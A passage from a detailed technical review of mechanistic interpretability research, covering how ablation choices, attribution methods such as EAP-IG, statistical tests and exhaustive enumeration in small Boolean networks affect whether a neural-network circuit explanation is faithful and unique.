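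Miller and colleagues mainly examine the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, which had recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose substantially. With the token positions kept separate, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. They find this concerning because ablating edges at specified positions most closely matches the original description of the circuit.

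Ablating with values from another input instead of averages lowered the score, although the drop for edges could have been chance. Ablating at every token position also lowered it. Across all combinations, this circuit's scores ranged from below 0%, where the wrong name was more likely than the right one, to above 100%. The effect of a given choice also doesn't carry over from one task to another. On a copying task, Makou and colleagues later found that accuracy was much *higher* when they kept all of a node's outgoing edges instead of only the selected ones.

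The faithfulness score even depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, while averaging the per-prompt percentages (75% and 200%) gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had divided the averages, and the other order gave substantially higher scores on the same circuit. The score also rose with the number of sentences used for the mean ablation, and was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

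These figures are all averages over prompts. On individual prompts the recovered share varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore get a good average by overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others, which the measure used by Wang and colleagues can't detect.

Replacement values can themselves push the model toward a particular answer. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the whole model left about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resample ablation left 0%, because the replacement values came from a prompt about a player of a different sport and pushed the model toward that sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. This doesn't refute its discoverers'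 claim, since they only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, but it shows how far a score can fall for reasons that have little to do with the circuit.

### Two correct circuits in a compiled model

Miller and colleagues tested whether these problems disappear when the algorithm is known. They used the same tiny compiled transformers as Conmy and colleagues, on which ACDC had done perfectly with zero ablation but poorly with corrupted inputs.

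One of these models computes, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. The model uses the edge from the input to the attention head in the second layer only for token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, and a circuit tested this way can leave the edge out. Replacing the value with zeros removes the position information and breaks the computation, so a circuit tested with zeros must include the edge.

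The answer key of Conmy and colleagues included this edge, although their searches used values from other inputs. Miller and colleagues replaced the key with one that matched the ablation, and changed the two older search methods, Subnetwork Probing and HISP, to work on edges instead of nodes. ACDC and both modified methods then recovered the circuit perfectly for this model and the one that reverses lists, so ACDC's poor scores in 2023 had come from the wrong answer key.

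So a small network with one known algorithm has two correct circuits, depending on the ablation. This is a weak kind of non-uniqueness, since the network contains no second way of doing the task. The two circuits are answers to different questions, one of which treats the token positions as given. Miller and colleagues make the same point about IOI. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who only wants to know how it picks the right name. When two papers report different circuits for "the same task", a difference in ablation is the first explanation to rule out.

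### EAP-IG, and one method that plainly fails

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates an edge's effect from the gradient on the clean prompt, and gives a score of zero wherever the output has levelled off. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this by borrowing integrated gradients, a technique for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output. Their method, EAP-IG, scores the edge from component u to component v as

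(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂L( z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) ) / ∂zᵥ, for k = 1 to m

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and z and z′ are the embeddings of the two prompts. L is the loss, for example the negative logit difference, and the gradient is taken at the input to v. With m = 5, the model runs on five blends of these embeddings, from 20% clean to fully clean, and the method averages the five gradients. With m = 1, it uses only the gradient on the clean prompt, and the formula reduces to EAP.

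For example, suppose the output is y = min(1, 2a), where an edge carries a = 1 on the clean prompt and a = 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the edge lowers y from 1 to 0, so the true effect has size 1. EAP gives the edge a score of 0 because the curve is flat at a = 1. The five blends put a at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, where the slopes are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. These average 0.8, which is much closer to the true effect. The blends also allow KL divergence as the loss, which EAP can't use.

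Hanna and colleagues compared the two methods against exact activation patching, which measures each edge's effect directly, on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They used each method to build circuits with the same numbers of edges, mostly between 30 and 1,000. They then rescaled the scores so that 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance on corrupted prompts.

The methods differed most clearly on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, while the other methods found working circuits with far fewer. EAP had missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, which is essential for this task. It had also selected many heads with no incoming edges. Hanna and colleagues pruned these heads because they receive no clean signal, which left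 nothing of the circuit at 100 and 200 edges.

EAP-IG also scored higher than EAP on naming the country for a capital, by at least 0.2 at every circuit size, and on Greater-Than, by about 0.1. Neither gradient method did well on IOI. With logit difference as the measure, both levelled off around 0.6, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8. When Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison in two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG was again at least as faithful as EAP wherever the two differed.

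So when EAP and EAP-IG return different circuits for verb agreement, the network needn't contain two mechanisms. One of the methods has simply failed.

But high faithfulness doesn't always mean that a circuit describes the model well. On a task about categories (for example, that diamonds are gems), EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, which exact patching never did. Hanna and colleagues suspect EAP-IG may have left out important heads that work against the right answer. Leaving them out would make the circuit perform better but describe the model less well, much as the 13-head IOI circuit of 2022 scored better than the full one.

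### High overlap, no faithfulness

Overlap between circuits is a poor guide to faithfulness, so comparing edge lists can't replace ablations. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the circuit found by hand, and its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%. On verb agreement, once the circuits had more than about 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, even though EAP-IG's was faithful and EAP's was not.

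An overlap score gives every component the same weight, so a circuit that shares nearly everything with a working one can score high even if it lacks the one edge that the rest depends on.

They also ran circuits on each other's tasks. Across all task pairs, overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges), but much of this came from the extremes, since circuits that share almost nothing rarely perform each other's tasks. In the middle range, the relationship did not hold. The circuits for capitals and for categories had a node IoU of 0.58, yet the category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task while the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. IoU is the same in both directions and can't explain this gap, which probably arises because the category circuit is much larger.

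These results show that a circuit very similar to a working one may fail, but they don't show that two very different circuits can both work. Hanna and colleagues expected that many circuits could reach a given level of faithfulness, but thought that a circuit that was also complete "should be relatively unique". They didn't test this, because checking completeness takes a lot of computation and it is unclear which ablations to use.

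### Which published circuits pass a strict test

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without something to compare it to. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual requirements into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits that researchers had been using as benchmarks. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence.** On each prompt, check whether the circuit or the full model does better at the task. A good stand-in should win about half the time, and Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
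- **Independence.** Remove the circuit and check whether the performance of what remains still varies with the full model's performance from prompt to prompt. If the circuit does all the work, it shouldn't.
- **Minimality.** Remove one edge and compare the damage with that from removing an irrelevant edge. To get irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those. A circuit edge counts as unnecessary if the data show that its removal does not reliably do more damage than 90% of these removals.

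| Circuit | How often it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, proportions | Always ties | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled, list reversal | Always ties | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The Docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, while an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges stood out from the random ones.

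None of the circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test. These failures are less serious than they sound, because the test counts how often a circuit scores higher than the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes. Passes also need careful interpretation, because a circuit passes when the data fail to show a problem, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real one.

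The independence test is the most relevant to whether a circuit is unique. If a network contained a second, separate circuit for the task, removing the first would leave a model that could still do it, and the test should detect this. The IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring circuits all failed, so in each case something outside the circuit still carried information about the task. The test can't distinguish whether that was a second circuit, a missing piece of the first, or backup heads that only become active after the removal.

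The minimality results are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit without much effect on faithfulness. The standard reference circuits therefore contain many edges that add little to faithfulness, and a search that leaves those edges out will return a different circuit without having found anything new.

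They also compared the circuits with random ones, built from random paths between input and output. Though small, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The Induction and Docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the edges.

From this they derived an indirect check on uniqueness. If the known circuit is the only one that works, a random circuit should be as faithful only when it contains the known one. As random circuits grow, the probability that one is as faithful should therefore rise together with the probability that it contains the known circuit. The two roughly did rise together, and the match was better for Induction than for Docstring. I wouldn't put much weight on this, since it rests on 100 random circuits and a comparison of plotted curves. The check would also miss an alternative circuit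 unless the random ones were large enough to contain all of it.

Removing a circuit proved an unreliable test on its own. For all four circuits from trained models, removal did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But for IOI and Greater-Than, ablation with corrupted inputs also did more damage when applied to the circuit than to the entire model. This anomaly did not occur with zero ablation.

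### Comparing methods at equal size

By 2025 there were enough search methods that comparing them one paper at a time had become impractical. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a shared benchmark with fixed prompts, fixed corrupted twins and a hidden test set. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 small up to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Faithfulness is

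f(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) )

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit with f = 1 has the same logit difference as the model.

They don't score single circuits. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and the benchmark computes two areas over the proportion k of edges kept:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

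CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the model. CMD, the circuit–model distance, measures how far a circuit departs from the model, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues separate the two because earlier work had used "faithfulness" for both.

Exact patching on IOI in GPT-2 small gives each edge a score. Keeping the edges with the largest effects in either direction produced circuits with a CMD of 0.02, meaning their behavior was very close to the model's. Keeping the edges that helped most produced a CPR of 2.30, meaning that, averaged over all sizes, these circuits had more than twice the model's logit difference. The same scores therefore yield two quite different families of circuits, and which is better depends on what the researcher means by faithful.

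These are some of the CMD scores, where lower is better and a dash marks a combination that was too costly to run:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
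| Uniform Gradient Sampling (a learned mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Information flow routes (no ablation) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs, the version of Hanna and colleagues, had the best average across the benchmark. Surprisingly, exact patching did far worse on Qwen-2.5 than the gradient methods, even though it measures what they only estimate. In a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit, exact patching ranked the true edges worse than random scores (an area under the ROC curve of 0.28, against 0.44). They suggest two reasons: exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

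The benchmark also supports the point about matching ablations. Its tests use values from corrupted prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when its search also used values from corrupted prompts, and 0.29 when its search used averages.

In the first column, five methods score 0.02 or 0.03, which looks like a good answer to whether different methods find equally faithful circuits at equal size. But both measures weight each size range by its width. Half of the score comes from circuits with between 50% and 100% of the edges, and circuits below 2%, the ones that people actually try to interpret, contribute almost nothing. Take a method whose circuits are useless up to 2% of the edges and perfect from 5% on. Its CMD would be about

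0.02 × 1 + 0.03 × ½ = 0.035

which is hardly distinguishable from the leaders. This may be why EAP-IG does so well here on IOI in GPT-2 small, when Hanna and colleagues found that it levelled off at 0.6 with up to about 3% of the edges (their corrupted prompts were also different). A tie on CMD doesn't establish that two methods' small circuits are equally faithful, and it contains no information about whether they chose the same edges.

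The large gaps in the table are more informative. On Qwen-2.5, exact patching and EAP-IG can't both be finding good circuits for IOI at the same sizes, so at least some of the disagreement between methods comes from one of them failing. Mueller and colleagues didn't score ACDC, so the benchmark doesn't show how the best-known search method compares with the gradient methods.

Researchers have since entered new circuit-finding methods in a competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that it worked particularly well to combine several methods, and to filter out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable. These results suggest that a single method's ranking of edges is fairly noisy, and some of that noise would show up as differences between circuits.

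## February 2025: counting every circuit in small networks trained on Boolean functions

When two searches find different circuits in a language model, one search may have failed, and the model has too many subgraphs to test them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using networks small enough for a computer to check every subgraph. They borrowed the term identifiability from statistics, where a model's parameters are identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one set of values for them. They asked whether the usual tests for explaining a network likewise allow only one explanation.

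### A network with 18 edges

The networks are multilayer perceptrons with two inputs, two hidden layers of k neurons each, and one output for each logic gate the network has to learn. A logic gate takes true-or-false values, written as 1 or 0, and returns a single true-or-false value. AND, for example, returns 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The training inputs are zeros and ones, with random noise added in many runs. Training stops once the mean squared error falls below 0.001 times the number of gates.

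The main example is a network with k = 3 that learns XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 edges, so there are at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to select a set of edges.

An explanation of such a network has to specify where the calculation happens and what is calculated there. Researchers can start from either end, and each strategy takes two searches:

| Strategy | What the search goes through | What has to hold |
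|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | Subgraphs of the network | The subgraph, run alone, gives the right answer on all test inputs |
| Circuit first | Ways to label each neuron of a passing circuit as a logic gate | The labels form a consistent mapping |
| Algorithm first | Logic formulas that compute the target gate | At least one perfect mapping exists |
| Algorithm first | Ways to assign a formula's intermediate steps to neurons | Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 |

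In the first search, Méloux and colleagues run each subgraph as if it were a complete network. Removed parts therefore contribute nothing, which amounts to zero ablation. They call a subgraph that makes no errors a perfect circuit.

For the third search, they list formulas built from AND, OR and negation that are no deeper than the network. For a network with three layers of neurons, counting the output layer, there are 56 such formulas for XOR.

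### Reading a neuron as a gate

A neuron's activation can be any number, while a gate has only two values. To read one as the other, the second search cuts the range of activations at some threshold t and labels everything above it 1 and everything below it 0. Suppose a neuron h has two parents, p and q, which already have labels. The search then looks for a gate g such that, on every test input,

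label(h) = g( label(p), label(q) )

If this holds for every neuron in the circuit, the mapping is consistent, meaning that translating the activations into labels and then applying the gates gives the same result as running the network and then translating.

A neuron's activations can often be split into 0s and 1s at more than one threshold. In one example network, a first-layer neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. A threshold of −0.003 separates the lowest level from the other two, which makes the neuron a NAND gate (0 only if both inputs are 1). A threshold of 0.321 separates the highest level from the other two, which makes the same neuron a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0). The search follows both readings layer by layer and counts every combination that works all the way to the output. It counts readings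 that differ only by swapping 0 and 1 as one. It leaves out gates spread over several neurons, so in that respect the count is too low.

A consistent mapping only has to fit what happens in ordinary runs. The algorithm-first strategy also requires the right response to interventions.

### Swapping values between two runs

One algorithm computes XOR as "at least one input is 1, and not both". It has two intermediate steps, V₁ = A OR B and V₂ = A NAND B, and its output is V₁ AND V₂. To test whether a neuron h carries V₁, a researcher can apply activation patching to both the network and the algorithm. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, with h set to the value it takes on another input, the source. They then do the same with V₁ in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree.

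With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the correct answer to both inputs is 0. But the algorithm now has V₁ = 1 from the source and V₂ = 1 from the base, so it outputs 1. If h carries V₁, the network should also output 1, even though it outputs 0 for each input alone.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of all ordered pairs of base b and source s on which the two agree:

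IIA = (1/n²) · Σ [ algorithm's output after the swap = network's output after the swap ]

Here n is the number of possible inputs, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. Two Boolean inputs have four possible combinations, which gives 16 pairs of base and source for each intermediate step. In four of these pairs the base and the source are the same, so the swap changes nothing and only tests ordinary accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes this special case.

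IIA can show that an account of a network is wrong even when the network makes no mistakes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that answers all four inputs correctly but has an IIA of 81.25%, because six of the 32 swaps (16 for each of two intermediate steps) did not give the output the account predicts.

Méloux and colleagues call a mapping perfect if its IIA is 1 for every intermediate step. They count only "minimal" mappings, filtering by set inclusion so that nested versions of a mapping aren't counted separately. They don't filter circuits this way.

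### Tens of thousands of explanations for XOR

The XOR network has seven neurons and contains 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from algorithms to the network. They tried only two algorithms and found a total of 159 perfect minimal mappings. The two strategies together give 45,702 explanations of the network.

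They describe most of these explanations as incompatible, meaning that two explanations cover the same behaviour at the same level of simplification but involve different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. "Incompatible" is too strong a word for the second case, because accounts of two copies of one mechanism can both be true.

In a second XOR network of the same shape, they found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, an average of about 1,900 per circuit. They list this network's results in more detail, so readers can check what those totals consist of.

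### Gates that differ only where the network never goes

One of the 59 circuits, number 8 in their list, has two neurons in each hidden layer and 24 interpretations. In interpretations 5 to 8, the first-layer neurons are a NAND gate and a NOR gate, and the second-layer neurons combine these as follows:

- P = NAND implies NOR, which is 0 only if NAND is 1 and NOR is 0. That happens when exactly one input is 1, so P is 1 when the inputs are equal (XNOR).
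- Q = NAND and not NOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 (XOR).

The output neuron takes P and Q as its parents. Since they are always opposites, only two of their four possible combinations ever occur. The four interpretations agree on everything except which gate the output neuron is:

| Output gate | P = 1, Q = 0 (inputs equal) | P = 0, Q = 1 (inputs differ) | P = 0, Q = 0 (never occurs) | P = 1, Q = 1 (never occurs) |
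|---|---|---|---|---|
| P implies Q (IMP) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not P (NOT A) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q (B) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q and not P (RNIMP) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The names in brackets come from the published list, where A and B stand for the neuron's two parents. All four gates give the same outputs in the two columns for combinations that the network uses. They differ only in the last two columns, and they cover every possibility there, since two unused combinations can be filled with zeros and ones in 2² = 4 ways. The count therefore includes four "interpretations" that no run of the network on its own inputs could tell apart.

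The same thing happens throughout the list. In interpretations 1 to 4, for example, one second-layer neuron is read as either an OR gate or a copy of its first parent. These differ only when the first parent, NAND, is 0 and the second, NOR, is 1, which is impossible. If two interpretations count as different only when they give some neuron a different value (0 or 1) on at least one of the four inputs, the 24 reduce to six.

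The remaining six come from where the thresholds lie. In the first layer, either neuron can be the NAND gate as long as the other is the NOR gate, which gives two options. For each option, the second-layer pair can be XNOR and NAND, XNOR and XOR, or AND and XOR. The first neuron of this pair activates least when the inputs differ, more when both are 0, and most when both are 1. It is XNOR with a low threshold and AND with a high one. Both labels describe the same neuron, and a description that kept all three activation levels would cover both.

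The duplication is probably worse for larger circuits. A neuron with three parents has eight possible combinations of labels, and the four inputs can produce at most four of them. If the search allows any function of three parents, at least 2⁴ = 16 functions will agree on every combination that occurs. Circuit 8 is one of the 12 sparsest in its network, and its 24 interpretations are far below the average of about 1,900, so the larger circuits must supply most of the total.

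A researcher could distinguish the four output gates by using interchange interventions to force P and Q into the missing combinations. For example, if P takes its value from a run with equal inputs while Q keeps its value from a run with unequal inputs, both are 1. The network's response might then fit only one gate, or it might fit none, because a label of 1 can stand for more than one level of activation. This is one reason to give more weight to the algorithm-first results, which are far fewer. The second network has 12 perfect mappings, compared with 114,230 interpretations.

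### One algorithm written four ways

Those 12 mappings belong to four of the 56 formulas for XOR. The first is the one above, "at least one input is 1, and not both". The second is the negation of "both inputs are 1, or neither is". By De Morgan's law, this is the first formula with every intermediate value negated, and the mappings for both use the same neurons. Any swap that confirms one also confirms the other. The third formula computes XOR the same way, then redundantly checks again that at least one input is 1. The fourth is the third with its intermediate values negated.

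So in this network, the algorithm-first search found one basic idea, with an optional redundant step. There is a real choice about location, since two different first-layer neurons can each serve as the one that registers "at least one input is 1". (Méloux and colleagues say that their larger experiments leave out trivial variations such as negated gates, so those counts may suffer less from this problem.)

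The first XOR network is the closest the experiments come to showing that two algorithms with different computations can fit the same network. One of the two algorithms tested there is again "at least one, and not both", and the other is "A but not B, or B but not A". When both inputs are 1, the intermediate steps are 1 and 0 in the first algorithm but both 0 in the second, so no relabelling turns one into the other. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, meaning that each correctly predicted the results of every swap. But a total of 159 mappings is unusual. In one later set of networks with k = 3, the average was about 10, although that includes networks trained on simpler gates than XOR.

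### What a perfect circuit has to do

The 85 and 59 perfect circuits are "perfect" only in task accuracy. There are four distinct inputs, apart from any noise, and a circuit passes if it gets the right answer on each. A mean squared error of 0.001 means the full network's outputs are typically within about 0.03 of the correct 0 or 1. With answers rounded to the nearest whole number, a circuit with outputs of 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.45 would still be perfect, though it has lost most of the difference between the two answers. Two input variables allow only 16 possible Boolean functions, so agreement with the network is much weaker evidence here than agreement across thousands of sentences would be in a language model.

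Padding may also inflate the count of 59, which includes both a circuit and any larger circuit that contains it, up to and including the full network. Six idle edges would be enough to make one core circuit count as 2⁶ = 64 circuits.

But circuit 8 suggests that padding can't be the whole explanation. It has two neurons in each hidden layer, so it uses at most ten of the network's 18 edges. Counting circuit 8 itself, at least 88 circuits contain all of its edges and leave no neuron without an input or an output. If extra edges were always harmless, all 88 would be perfect circuits, but the network has only 59. Adding edges must therefore often break a working circuit. It can do so because each neuron sums its inputs, and an extra contribution can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The faithfulness test is therefore not monotonic, and Hadad and colleagues showed that removing one part at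 a time can stop too early when that is the case.

It is not known how many mechanisms the 59 circuits represent. Méloux and colleagues don't report how many of the circuits are minimal in the plain sense, or how much they overlap. The enumeration does show that several subgraphs pass exactly the same test, and this result doesn't depend on a search method, a ranking of edges or a threshold for keeping them.

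### Wider layers, more gates, noisier inputs

To see whether the XOR networks were special, Méloux and colleagues trained many more networks, varying one condition at a time. In the basic version, each network has k = 3 and learns one gate, either AND, OR, XOR or IMP (A implies B).

Testing every circuit in the larger networks took too much computation, so the researchers tested only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components. The circuit counts for these networks are therefore lower bounds on the number of subgraphs that pass. They aren't lower bounds on the number of mechanisms, because a smaller circuit and its padded version can both leave out more than 30% of the components and be counted separately. The restriction does exclude the largest circuits, which have the most room for padding.

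Width had the largest effect. As k went from 2 to 5, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. Méloux and colleagues had thought the counts might instead fall in larger networks, since a larger network might do the task with a small part of itself and leave the rest inactive. But some increase is not surprising, because the number of ways to select edges grows from about a thousand at k = 2 to about a trillion at k = 5. A later study of small Boolean networks, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also reports many more equivalent circuits in wider networks, and only a weak link between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparsity.

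These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. A network can compute a gate correctly and still match none of the candidate explanations, so the criteria can be too strict for some networks and too loose for others.

Training on more gates at once had the opposite effect to widening the network. With k fixed at 3, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, as one would expect if the network has less spare capacity for each gate. The changes from four gates to the maximum of six weren't statistically significant. The experiment's design may partly explain this. The gates came from a list of four gates and their negations, so any five must include a gate and its negation, and a network can get the second from the first by reversing the weights into the output. The fifth and sixth gates may therefore have required little extra computation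 in the hidden layers.

Noise in the training inputs pulled the counts in different directions. These are averages over networks:

| Count | Without noise | With noise | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 | < 0.001 |
| Interpretations per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 | < 0.001 |
| Total interpretations | 107,000 | 285,000 | < 0.001 |
| Algorithms with a perfect mapping | 2.70 | 2.56 | 0.766 |
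| Total minimal mappings | 9.86 | 9.89 | 0.959 |

Noise nearly halved the number of circuits but more than doubled the number of interpretations, so whether it makes a network "more identifiable" depends on which of the two you count. The algorithm-first counts barely changed, and those results are few enough to read one by one, unlike a list of 107,000.

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the networks have so many explanations because training stops before they implement the gate exactly. They varied the error at which training stops from 0.1 down to 0.000001. The least trained networks, with a cutoff of 0.1, had fewer circuits and fewer interpretations per circuit than the others, and these counts didn't vary significantly among the lower cutoffs. Longer training modestly reduced the number of algorithms with a perfect mapping, but only at a cutoff of 0.00001 or less. The number of mappings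 per algorithm stayed the same.

In the last variation, Méloux and colleagues randomly weighted how often each of the four inputs appeared in the training data of 100 networks. They measured the balance of each data set by its entropy, which is 2 bits when all four inputs are equally common. Networks trained on more skewed data tended to have more circuits and more interpretations in total, but fewer interpretations per circuit. The direction of the effect on circuits is fairly clear (p = 0.001), but its size isn't. The fitted line, 556 − 326 × entropy, predicts −96 circuits for perfectly balanced data, so a straight line can't describe the whole range. The algorithm-first counts again did not change significantly.

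### Networks that never learned anything

Some networks happen to compute a logic gate with their initial random weights. Méloux and colleagues report that these networks can also have several valid explanations, but give no counts.

Unlike the shuffled network in the control experiment of Conmy and colleagues, these random networks can do their task, so something in them must be responsible and the explanations aren't simply false alarms. But training didn't arrange their weights into a mechanism for the task, so passing the tests is no evidence that a network learned the algorithm. This result also suggests that the large counts don't depend on anything peculiar to training, such as a tendency to create redundant parts. They may come largely from how many subgraphs and labels a small network offers, and how easily each can pass the tests.

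### From Boolean gates to handwritten digits

Counting every circuit is impossible in a large network but sometimes possible in part of one. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Its layers have 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 units. They split the network at the first three-unit layer, ran the training images through the front part, and used that layer's three outputs for each image as inputs to the back part, which has only 21 edges. The circuit search found 3,209 valid circuits there.

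They extend this result to the whole network. Any valid circuit in the front part can continue into any of the 3,209 circuits, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if the front part has one, and none otherwise. They conclude that the problem doesn't seem to disappear with much larger networks and more complex data.

The condition is easy to satisfy, because the whole front part reproduces itself perfectly and so counts as a valid circuit. But if the whole front part is used, the result shows very little about large networks. The front part contains 117,120 of the full network's 117,141 edges, so circuits that include all of it can differ only in the last 21, and any two have an IoU above 0.999. Substantially different circuits would require several different circuits in the front part, which is too large to search. The argument also assumes that the two parts still work when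 joined. A front circuit that only approximately reproduces the three numbers could make a back circuit fail even if it passed with the exact numbers.

The MNIST experiment adds a test on inputs that aren't Boolean. The back part of the network receives a different triple of real numbers for each image, so a circuit has to be right on far more than four cases, and thousands of circuits still are. This partly answers the worry about the XOR test. However, distinguishing a zero from a one is among the easiest tasks in image recognition, and the front part may already have mostly separated the two digits.

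Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks differ drastically from language models and that the problem may not carry over, but they argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at larger scales has to show why.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation, for example the circuit with the fewest parts, would settle which one to accept. They report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why one should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node. Sparsity also cannot distinguish between the 24 interpretations of circuit 8, which have the same number of parts because they all belong to the same circuit.

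They also consider whether uniqueness matters, and conclude that it depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict or control a network's behaviour can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably, even if others would work equally well, but someone who wants to understand how the network works has a problem if the accepted tests permit several conflicting answers. Researchers had already disagreed along these lines about whether an explanation can count as correct if the experiment behind it may have activated normally dormant pathways. One reply was that such an explanation still meets the practical goals of prediction and manipulation.

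A third possibility is that no set of tests will yield a single answer. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different underlying quantities but give identical predictions. The comparison suits some of their cases better than others. No experiment can decide between the two formulations, but the four output gates of circuit 8 would not all give the same output if P and Q were both 0, which a researcher can test by setting both to 0.

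For those who do want a unique explanation, the paper suggests combining several kinds of test or adopting the stricter requirements of causal abstraction, the theory behind IIA. Under the full theory, an explanation must account for every state of the network, including the parts it leaves out, and give causal grounds for leaving them out. None of the four searches required this. Researchers have since tried stricter tests on similarly small networks.

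## 2025 to 2026: whether stricter tests shorten the list in small networks

In the Boolean counts of February 2025, a circuit passed if it gave the right answer on every test input, which means four cases when the inputs are noise-free. A harder test might rule out most of the circuits that passed. In 2026, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, titled "Which Circuit is it?", tried several harder tests on the same kind of network. The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, comes closest to identifying a single circuit. The work is a collaboration with a group called Groundless.

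The team trained small multilayer perceptrons on logic gates and searched every subcircuit of one that had learned XOR. They describe this network as having two hidden layers of two neurons each, which would make ten edges. However, they label their leading subcircuits with numbers up to 47, and four hidden neurons allow only 16 combinations, so the network may have been wider or the numbering may follow another scheme. The network's neurons use the tanh function, which keeps their values between −1 and 1. A positive output counts as 1 and a negative one as 0.

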